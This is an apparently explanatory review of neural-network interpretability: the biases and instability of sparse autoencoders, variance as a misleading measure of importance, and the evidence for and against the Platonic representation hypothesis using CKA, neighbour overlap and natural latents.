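| ReLU | Replaces negative values with zero | Everything on one side of a flat boundary | Those that a flat boundary can separate from the rest |
| JumpReLU | Replaces values below a threshold with zero | Everything on one side of a flat boundary | Those that a flat boundary can separate from the rest |
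| TopK | Keeps the k largest values | A group of pyramids that widen outwards | Those that differ in direction and all have the same number of dimensions |

Suppose a network represents mild, medium and strong pain at distances of 1, 2 and 3 along one direction. One flat boundary can separate strong pain from the rest, and another can separate mild pain, but isolating medium pain takes both. TopK would also have difficulty, because all three lie in the same direction. It has another problem with concepts that span different numbers of dimensions, because it uses the same number of items for every input. Weekdays, for example, occupy a plane, while other researchers have found a single direction for whether a statement is true.

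Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial data, on real activations in partly artificial experiments, and on large natural datasets. Each variant missed concepts that violated its assumptions. They also designed a variant, SpaDE, that allows for curved boundaries and concepts with different numbers of dimensions. It found concepts that the others had missed.

To pick the right autoencoder variant, the analyst has to know how the network arranges its concepts, which is what he wanted to learn from the autoencoder. Hindupur and colleagues concede that nobody has a complete account of the true arrangement. SpaDE is better suited to two properties that earlier studies have found in networks, but it presumably misses some concepts too.

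The encoder can also affect the angles between features. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, start with an encoder that has to use the same directions as the dictionary and can't add constants. Suppose two dictionary items of length 1 have an inner product of 0.5, and an activation is their sum, so the encoder should output 1 for each item. For the first item, it takes the inner product with the activation and gets 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 instead. Making the items perpendicular reduces their inner product to zero and corrects the output. If the encoder can add a constant of −0.5, the output is correct even when the items overlap.

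In their experiments on a small language model, Costa and Tolooshams found that the more constrained designs reduced the overlap between items active together. But related concepts can overlap for good reason, as neighbouring months do when the months are arranged in a circle. An analyst who finds two related concepts at right angles therefore has to ask whether the angle comes from the network or the encoder.

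### Curved features

A dictionary item is a single straight direction, but months and weekdays lie on rings. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, study what sparse autoencoders make of such shapes. (A manifold, in their use, is a curved structure with few dimensions.) Applied to the ring of months, the possible outcomes are:

- **Capture.** A few items span the plane of the ring, and the same ones are active for every month, in different proportions.
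- **Tiling.** Each item responds to one stretch of the ring, such as late spring, and together the items cover it.
- **Dilution.** Many overlapping items respond, some to narrow stretches and some to wide ones, so no small group of them represents the ring.

To see when each occurs, they made artificial 128-dimensional activations by summing points from a few known shapes, and trained autoencoders with 512 dictionary items on them. Capture was best when about four items were active at a time. With fewer, the autoencoders split each shape among unrelated groups of items, and with many more, they produced dilution. The analyst sets the number of active items, so whether a ring is visible as a ring depends partly on that setting. In real language models, the team found mixtures of capture and tiling that they class as dilution.

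An autoencoder that reconstructs the activations accurately must still preserve the ring in its code, but an analyst who reads one item at a time may take "April" and "late spring" for unrelated concepts. Bhalla and colleagues therefore grouped items by whether they tended to be active together or to exclude one another. In the artificial data, the groups matched the true shapes closely enough to reconstruct them. The researchers consider this approach unreliable for items that respond to several different things, but the best available for now.

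To show that the model uses these curved shapes, they also moved an activation gradually from Wednesday to Thursday, and its next-word probabilities shifted smoothly. This is weak evidence that anything lies between the two days, because gradually blending two separate states would also shift the probabilities smoothly. Gupta and colleagues' test with clock times suggested that the weekdays are separate states.

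### Untrained networks and different seeds

One way to test whether a trained network learned the meaningful items that a sparse autoencoder finds in it is to apply the same tool to a network with random weights. Thomas Heap and colleagues did this in 2025 with language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They scored the items with a common automatic test, in which a language model describes the texts that activate an item and then uses the description to predict which other texts will activate it. Items from the random networks scored about as well as items from the trained ones.

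A model with random weights can preserve structure already in the input, such as the differences between words. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for "Paris" that is easy to describe and comes from the text. A defender of the method can reply that the autoencoder did its job and the test was too easy. A feature that responds to one word can appear in an untrained model, but one that responds to irony in many different wordings probably requires training. If this is right, analysts need to measure how abstract a feature is as well as how easy it is to describe.

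The other control changes only the autoencoder's random seed. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with about 131,000 items on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, and only about 30% of the items recurred across seeds. TopK autoencoders were less stable than ReLU ones. Squires and Ravikumar point out that, as a result, changing the "same" concept can alter the network's activations differently depending on which autoencoder the analyst trained.

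Bhalla and colleagues defend the method by arguing that some of this instability is harmless. One run might divide the ring of months into items centred on January, April, July and October, and another into items centred on February, May, August and November. No item recurs, but both dictionaries cover the same ring. If so, matching groups of items should span the same plane, which can be checked. This defence would not apply to an unstable item for something without neighbours on a curve, such as a particular bridge.

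Another defence is that a dictionary can be useful without being unique. Bhalla and colleagues cite the use of dictionaries to debug models that companies have deployed, and to find possible signs of disease in a model trained on epigenetic data. An engineer looking for a fault needs an item that tracks it, and it matters little that another run would have produced a different item. The defence is weaker when a researcher presents the dictionary as a list of the concepts that a network uses.

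Later designs, such as Matryoshka autoencoders, are meant to correct particular biases. A Matryoshka autoencoder trains nested dictionaries, so that a small dictionary has to reconstruct the activations without using the larger ones that contain it. This makes it harder for a specific item, such as "red circle", to replace a general one, such as "red". It also replaces a preference for specific items with a preference for general ones, which is an improvement only if the network itself has the general concept.

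How much an analyst may claim about an item depends on which controls it has passed.

| Control | What an analyst may claim if the item passes | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| The item is absent when the same tool analyses an untrained copy of the network on the same text | Training helped to produce the feature | Whether it comes from the text, the training target or the optimiser |
| The item recurs with new random seeds | The feature is not an accident of one run of the tool | Whether the tool's design favours it |
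| The item recurs in a variant with different assumptions | The feature is not peculiar to one design | Whether the variants share some other assumption, such as straight directions |
| Changing the activation along the item changes the output as predicted | The output depends on that direction | Whether a different set of directions would explain the output equally well |

### Why variance does not measure importance

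Even an analyst with a stable dictionary may misjudge which features matter. Many methods treat a feature as important if it accounts for much of the variance in the activations. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the directions along which the activations vary most, and researchers often look only at the first few.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where principal component analysis gives a misleading picture of what a network computes. A small network received lists of binary values and had to report two features of each list. One feature was easy, because a weighted sum of the inputs could compute it, and the other was highly non-linear. The network reported both perfectly on new lists. But in its last layer before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. The first few principal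 components showed clear clusters for the easy feature and almost no sign of the hard one. Even most of the units that carried information about the hard feature varied more with the easy one.

The network could still output both features equally well, because reading a binary feature requires only telling its two values apart. If one unit is 3 or −3 depending on the easy feature, and another is 1 or −1 depending on the hard one, the next layer can read either feature from the sign alone. Yet the variances are 9 and 1, so the easy feature accounts for 90% of the total.

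Part of the gap arises because networks tend to learn simple features first, and features learned earlier tend to occupy more of the representation. When the experimenters trained a network on the hard feature before the easy one, the gap narrowed but did not disappear. Features that were more common in the data also took up more of the variance.

The rest comes mostly from the variety of ways to compute a non-linear feature. For example, to compute "exactly one of A and B is true", one network might add the outputs of a unit for "A but not B" and a unit for "B but not A". Another might subtract the output of a unit for "both A and B" from that of a unit for "A or B".

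| A, B | Units "A but not B", "B but not A" | Units "A or B", "both" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |

Both pairs of units give the right answer in every case. But the first pair cannot distinguish 0, 0 from 1, 1, and the second cannot distinguish 1, 0 from 0, 1, so no formula converts either representation into the other. A large network may use several such solutions at once, which spreads the hard feature over many dimensions, so little of the variance corresponds to the answer itself. This can also make networks that compute the same hard feature look dissimilar.

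The experiments used small networks and artificial tasks, though Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in other architectures, including transformers, and under various optimisers. They also ask whether "bias" is the right word, since the two features require different computations. The learner and the dataset produce the unequal shares, but the method of analysis leads to the mistake of reading them as a ranking of importance.

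Sparse autoencoders can lead to the same mistake because their reconstruction error is a sum of squares. Suppose the dictionary contains an item for each value of the two units in the example. For a value x, the entry z that minimises (x − z)² + λz is x − λ/2, or zero if λ is more than 2x. With λ between 2 and 6, the autoencoder keeps the easy feature and drops the hard one, although the network uses both.

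Lampinen and colleagues discuss homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it, as an extreme case. The patterns in the encrypted numbers need not resemble those in the original data, so an analyst without the key could find no trace of the quantities involved. Nothing suggests that the computations in ordinary networks are this hard to detect. For these networks, changing a feature and observing the output measures the feature's importance better than variance does. In the example with two units, erasing either feature would reduce the network to guessing on the task that depends on it, even though one feature accounts for nine times as much variance as the other.

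## Agreement between models as evidence about the world

If a feature recurs when an analyst retrains a sparse autoencoder with a new random seed, it is not an accident of one run. Some researchers extend this reasoning to whole networks. If networks with different designs and training data arrive at the same representation, no single design or dataset can explain it, and the obvious thing they still share is the world. Similarly, a measurement of a mountain's height is more credible when surveyors with different instruments agree on it.

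Agreement between networks is stronger evidence when their errors are more independent. Suppose the world lacks some feature, and each of five networks has a 20% chance of adding it. If their errors are independent, all five will add it in 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, of cases, so unanimous agreement would be strong evidence that the feature is real. If the feature comes from a component that all five share, they will all add it 20% of the time, and checking the other four networks provides no more evidence than checking the first.

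### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues, who compared the colour layouts in pictures and text, defend the strongest version of this argument. Their Platonic representation hypothesis is that neural networks with different training targets, data and kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and the reality behind them is how likely events in the world are to occur, separately and together.

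"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) draws its main evidence from two comparisons. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had representations more similar to one another. The second comparison gave Wikipedia pictures to vision models and the captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its arrangement of the captions matched a vision model's arrangement of the pictures. Language models with a closer match also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

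Huh and colleagues also cite experiments with stitched networks. A researcher runs the early layers of one network, passes the activations through a simple trained map, and uses the later layers of another network to finish the task. If the combination performs well, the two representations are compatible. In one experiment, a single linear map was enough to connect a vision model to a language model, which could then caption pictures and answer questions about them.

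"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes that networks converge because each additional task rules out some representations, so few remain that work for a network that performs many tasks. Larger networks can also express more functions, which makes them more likely to find the best one. But people choose the tasks, so networks could also converge on whatever representation suits human purposes.

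The hypothesis also has a mathematical argument behind it, which applies to an idealised world:

1. The world consists of separate events, some of which tend to occur close together.
2. Every event has exactly one picture and one caption, and either is enough to identify the event.
3. A network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur together from random pairs. With unlimited capacity and perfect training, the inner product of two representations becomes the pointwise mutual information of the observations, plus a constant.
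4. Because of step 2, two pictures occur together exactly as often as the events they record, and so do the two captions. The picture network and the caption network therefore end up with the same table of inner products, apart from the constant, and so with the same arrangement.

No real sensor satisfies step 2, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. Touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour. The proof shows that observers who lose no information will agree, but it doesn't rule out agreement between observers who have lost information.

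Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) question step 3 in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. The table would have to cover billions of observations, and they know of no evidence that it is simple enough to fit in a network's representation, which has at most a few thousand dimensions. It is also unclear why the result should apply to language models, which learn by predicting the next word.

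### Two measures of agreement

Two networks can have different numbers of units, so researchers compare the relations between items instead of the activations. One measure finds each item's k nearest neighbours in each network, then averages, across items, the share of neighbours that the two networks have in common.

The other measure, CKA, uses the similarities between all pairs of items. Let X and Y be tables of the two networks' activations, with a row for each item and a column for each unit, and subtract each column's average from its entries. Then

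CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The numerator is large when units in one network rise and fall together with units in the other.

Suppose two networks have just one unit each, with these activations for six pictures:

| | Lemon | Lime | Cat | Dog | Car | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
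| Network B | 10 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 |

With k = 1, every item has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the overlap is 1. With k = 2, the lemon's nearest neighbours are the lime and the cat in A, but the lime and the dog in B. Half of each list matches, as it does for the other five items, so the overlap is 0.5. When each network has one unit, CKA is the squared correlation between the two rows, which here is 0.25.

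The same two networks can therefore score 1, 0.5 or 0.25. To interpret a score, we also need to know what unrelated networks would get. For neighbour overlap, the score expected by chance is k/(n − 1), where n is the number of items. With six items, that is 0.2 for k = 1 and 0.4 for k = 2, so the overlap of 0.5 is barely above chance.

### Correcting for width and depth

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the chance level of CKA grows with the width of the networks. If two networks have d units each and their activations on n items are independent random numbers, CKA averages about d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, the average is about 0.5 for networks with 1,024 units and 0.8 for networks with 4,096. More capable networks are usually wider, so raw CKA can rise with capability even if the networks have nothing in common.

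Depth also inflates the scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. A network with 12 layers and one with 32 have 384 pairs of layers, so at least one pair may well match closely by luck.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the pictures, then repeat the whole procedure, including the search for the best pair of layers. They do this many times and find the score that only 5% of the shuffled runs exceed. This threshold becomes the new zero, while a perfect match still scores 1. For example, a raw score of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 becomes (0.85 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = 0.25.

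In a test on 204 pairs of vision and language models and 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, the correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for neighbour overlap with k = 10 stayed near 0.85. A further test suggested that the models increasingly agree about which items are neighbours but not about how far apart the items are.

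Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an Aristotelian representation hypothesis, that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods. However, a correlation of 0.45 is still positive, and it measures how steadily agreement grows with capability rather than how much agreement there is. Even so, their result considerably weakens the argument from convergence. Networks A and B agree completely about nearest neighbours, but that agreement alone does not show whether fruit belongs next to animals or next to vehicles.

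### Neighbours without distances

Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them, so the two measures differ in two ways. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these differences with a measure that is global but ignores distances. It takes each network's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items, and calculates the share of links that the two trees have in common. A's tree links the six pictures in the order of the table, and B's tree links them in the order cat, dog, lemon, lime, car, lorry. Three of the five links are the same, so the score is 0.6.

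In the same test with 204 model pairs, this score also rose with capability after calibration. You et al. conclude that agreement extends beyond local neighbourhoods. But a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are local. In the example, all three shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour. This overlap between the two measures probably helps explain why they ranked the model pairs almost identically (correlation 0.97). Counting only the links between distant groups would be a better test of global agreement.

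They also gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the two networks. The models kept 39% of their neighbour score and 35% of their tree score under a rule that cuts a link's weight by about 60% for a 10% difference in length. Lower scores are unsurprising, since any stricter rule lowers them. Agreement also rose less with capability as the rule became stricter, which is more informative. Both teams therefore find little convergence in distances, but disagree about whether the convergence in neighbours is only local. They used the same captioned pictures and largely the same models, so their agreement about distances isn't independent confirmation.

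Bangachev and colleagues explain how networks can agree on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. In their account, each item has a few attributes, which are the signal that all networks pick up. Each network adds a bias, because it has its own direction for each attribute and emphasises some attributes more than others. It also adds noise, because it learned from limited data.

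Suppose a lemon shares "fruit" and "sour" with a lime but only "yellow" with a tennis ball. In a network that gives every attribute a length of 1 and its own perpendicular direction, the lemon's inner product is 2 with the lime and 1 with the ball. If another network gives "yellow" a length of 1.2, the lemon's inner product with the ball becomes 1.44. The lemon's inner product with the lime is still larger, but by a smaller ratio.

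This account was tested on 30 representations from text, image and combined models. Subtracting each model's average activation, which removes part of its bias, increased agreement between every pair. Rewriting the activations with sparse autoencoders, which should isolate the attributes, increased neighbour overlap for most pairs, especially between text and image models. Language models and text-embedding models also agreed more about common words than about rare ones. The shortfall in agreement was roughly proportional to 1/√f, where f is the word's frequency, as sampling error usually is, so a word four times as common has about half the shortfall.

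The account assumes that an item's attributes depend only on the item, but the ugly duckling theorem implies that somebody has to decide which attributes count. The models learned from text and pictures that people made, so the shared signal could consist of human categories. The result for common words also fits this explanation, because a word's frequency depends on what people write about.

Bangachev and colleagues also doubt that chance explains why wide networks have higher CKA scores. A wider network has room to make its attribute directions closer to perpendicular, which would make wide networks really more alike. This objection affects the theory behind the calibration more than the calibration itself, because Gröger and colleagues shuffled the activations of real networks rather than relying on the formula for random numbers.

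### Untrained models that agree

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) found that trained language models agreed less with each other than untrained ones did. This is presumably the opposite of what would happen if training brought networks closer to a shared model of reality. Usama and Chang gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness to 14 models from eight families. The trained models had an average CKA of 0.612 with each other, compared with 0.864 for versions with random weights. Neighbour overlap was also lower with training, at 0.435 compared with 0.592. They conclude that much of the agreement comes from the models' shared architecture, and that training drives them apart.

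Width could explain much of the CKA figure for the untrained models, since two sets of random activations with 3,000 units each would score about 0.79 on 800 problems. But it can't explain the neighbour overlap, which would be less than 0.01 by chance. Some of the agreement may also come from the input rather than the architecture, because all the models received the same problems and random layers tend to preserve similarities in the input.

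In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) compared Qwen2-0.5B with FLAN-T5, two small language models of different designs, and reported a result that conflicts with theirs.

| | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| CKA, Usama and Chang | 0.612 | 0.864 |
| CKA, Cárdenas Piepereit | 0.013 to 0.015 | 0.81 to 0.82 |
| Neighbour overlap, Usama and Chang | 0.435 | 0.592 |
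| Neighbour overlap, Cárdenas Piepereit | 0.18 to 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.06 |

The two studies agree about CKA but not about neighbour overlap. The inputs may explain the difference, since Cárdenas Piepereit used 24 pairs of related concepts instead of long problems. When the input is a word or two, an untrained model's representations depend mostly on its own random embeddings, so there is no reason to expect two such models to produce the same neighbours. His sample is also so small that random numbers would produce a CKA above 0.9 for models of this width, which means his untrained score of 0.81 is not evidence of similarity.

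A defender of the Platonic hypothesis can reply that training may replace one kind of agreement with another. Untrained models might agree that two problems are similar because the problems use the same words, and trained models because the problems are about the same thing. Total agreement could then fall even as agreement about the world grew. A single score for all the problems can't show whether this happened.

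Usama and Chang also divided the problems by difficulty. The models' representations were more similar on problems that most of the models got wrong (CKA 0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830). In mathematics the pattern was reversed, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few ways to get arithmetic right, while on other hard problems the models spread their attention over all the words and so end up in similar states.

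### Agreement about what?

Landau and Keren argue that no amount of agreement between networks can show what a network represents. Neighbour overlap and CKA compare one network's states with another's, not with anything outside the networks. Two networks could arrange a set of pictures identically even if a given state represented dogs in one and dogs or badly lit horses in the other. The objection applies equally to the Aristotelian and Platonic hypotheses.

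Huh and colleagues link their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view in the philosophy of science that successful theories gradually reveal the structure of the world. This link invites an objection from Landau and Keren, who accept that networks may develop similar and useful structures, but not that this shows the networks are recovering reality.

The best reply starts with a weaker claim, which Landau and Keren themselves describe, that networks converge on the statistical structure that generates their observations. That claim does not require a theory of content. A defender who wants to make a stronger claim can use Nicholas Shea's account, on which a state's content depends on how the rest of the system uses it to succeed. If two networks use matching states in the same way, and succeed at the same tasks because of it, there is good reason to think the states represent the same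 thing. Stitched networks offer some evidence of this, because the later layers of one network can successfully use the states of another.

More direct tests of how language models use shared information are less encouraging. Usama and Chang trained a classifier to predict from one model's activations whether its answer would be correct, then applied it to other models. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 63% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing this information from a model changed only 1.5 to 5.5% of its answers, depending on the problem set. The models seem to share a little information that they hardly use. Agreement between models, measured by CKA, was 0.875 up to the layer where a classifier could first predict correctness better than chance, and 0.274 after it.

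Cárdenas Piepereit tested whether one model can use another's activations. For each of three pairs of models, he trained a small network to translate one model's activations into the other's. When he translated the activations for a question, the closest match among 20 candidates was the right question in 45 to 50% of cases, compared with 5% by chance. He then inserted the translated activations into the second model while it was generating text. Only one of the three pairs showed an effect: the output resembled the right question in 7 of 30 trials, compared with none when he inserted the activations for a wrong question. Even in that pair, the model seldom answered the question. When he inserted the activations for a question asking for the square of 9, it wrote about the area of a triangle. The sample is small, but it shows that two models' activations can match well after translation without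 the models being able to use them.

Even complete success on such tests would show only that the networks represent the same thing, which could still be a human category or an artefact of cameras.

### Natural latents

John Wentworth and David Lorell ask a more precise question in *Natural Latents* (2025). If two agents make the same predictions about the same observations but explain them with different latent variables, when can one agent be certain that its variable can be translated into the other's terms?

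They answer that the variable must satisfy two conditions. Two parts of the world might be the left and right halves of a painted wall, which Alice sees in constant light. The wall has random scuffs, and her latent variable is the colour of the paint, expressed as three cone responses.

- **Mediation.** Once Alice knows the variable, the left half contains no further information about the right half. The paint's colour satisfies this condition because the scuffs on one side are unrelated to those on the other.
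- **Redundancy.** Either half alone is enough to determine the variable. The colour satisfies this condition too, but the pattern of scuffs on the left doesn't, because the right half does not reveal it.

A variable that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. Suppose Bob explains the wall with another variable that also mediates between the halves, such as the tin the paint came from. Bob's variable must then determine Alice's colour. If the colour could still vary once he knew the tin, the left half would reveal it and so tell him something new about the right half, which means the tin would not mediate between them. Alice's colour is therefore a function of any variable Bob uses that mediates between the halves. If Bob's variable is also redundant, it is in turn a function of Alice's colour.

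*Natural Latents* shows that the conditions for such a guarantee are necessary as well as sufficient. A natural latent is both the smallest variable that mediates between the observations and the largest that each of them reveals. Systems that can pass on only limited information, or that can't rely on any single input, will therefore often represent it. This would explain, without appealing to Platonism, why different networks might converge. It could also explain how people can communicate, since words that stand for natural latents are translatable in principle, although speakers still have to work out which word goes with which latent.

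The guarantee holds only if both agents make the same predictions about the same observables. If Bob has Alice's three cone types and a fourth, his natural latent for the wall consists of four numbers. He can translate it into hers by dropping one number, but she can't recover that number from her three, and two paints that look different to him may look the same to her. The theorem shows what agents will agree about once their observations are fixed, but not how much of the wall those observations capture.

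### What trichromats agree about

Trichromats of every country and language agree that colour has three dimensions because they have three types of cone, so their agreement is not evidence that light itself has three dimensions. Testing more trichromats would not reveal that the number depends on the observer, but testing a hummingbird, which has four types of cone, might.

Agreement among trichromats is good evidence that the differences they see between lights are real, but poor evidence that they see every difference. If they consistently tell two lights apart in a fair side-by-side test, the lights must differ. When they agree that two lights match, the lights may still be metamers, which have different spectra but look the same to them.

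Agreement about a feature is evidence about the world only to the extent that the observers differ at the stage that might have produced it. People with different brains, languages and upbringings are independent witnesses on many questions, but not on how many dimensions colour has.

### The stages that current models share

The 204 pairs of models differ less than the contrast between pictures and text suggests.

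| Stage | What the vision and language models share | How they differ |
|---|---|---|
| World | The events and objects that people record | Some subjects are more common in text than in pictures |
| Sensor | Cameras designed for human eyes, and writers with human senses | Text omits most visual detail |
| Dataset | Material that people chose to make and keep | Pictures or words |
| Learner | Transformers whose weights an optimiser adjusts step by step | Size and training target |
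| Method of analysis | The same 1,024 captioned pictures and the same measures | Nothing |

Agreement between a vision model and a language model can't come from the edges of JPEG blocks, because text has no pixels, or from spelling, if the vision model was trained without captions. Human interests are harder to rule out. Both models may place cats near dogs because the animals are alike, or because people keep both as pets, photograph them on the same sofas and write about them in the same articles.

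The shared architecture may also contribute to the agreement. Cárdenas Piepereit found that three models that read text only from left to right agreed more with each other, as measured by CKA, than with FLAN-T5, whose encoder reads in both directions. Neighbour overlap did not show this difference, so the evidence is mixed.

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis et al., 2025) reviews 25 studies that compare models with a very different learner, the brain, using scans of people reading, listening or watching. Most of the studies fit a linear map from a model's activations to brain activity and measure how well it predicts the scans. Several found that larger models predict the scans better, which López-Cardona and colleagues count as support for the Platonic hypothesis.

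In one of the studies they review, however, Lin and colleagues found that the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed when trained models were compared with untrained ones of the same width and architecture. In another, Hosseini and colleagues found that a model trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions. It is also doubtful whether brains are independent of the dataset, since human brains produced all the text the models learned from.

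A stronger test would use networks whose sensors and data depend less on people, such as one trained on radar echoes that a satellite collects over the whole planet on a fixed schedule. If its neighbourhoods matched those of a language model better than chance, human eyes and human interests would be less likely to explain the match. Researchers would still have to choose which places to compare and what text to pair with each echo, so some human influence would remain.
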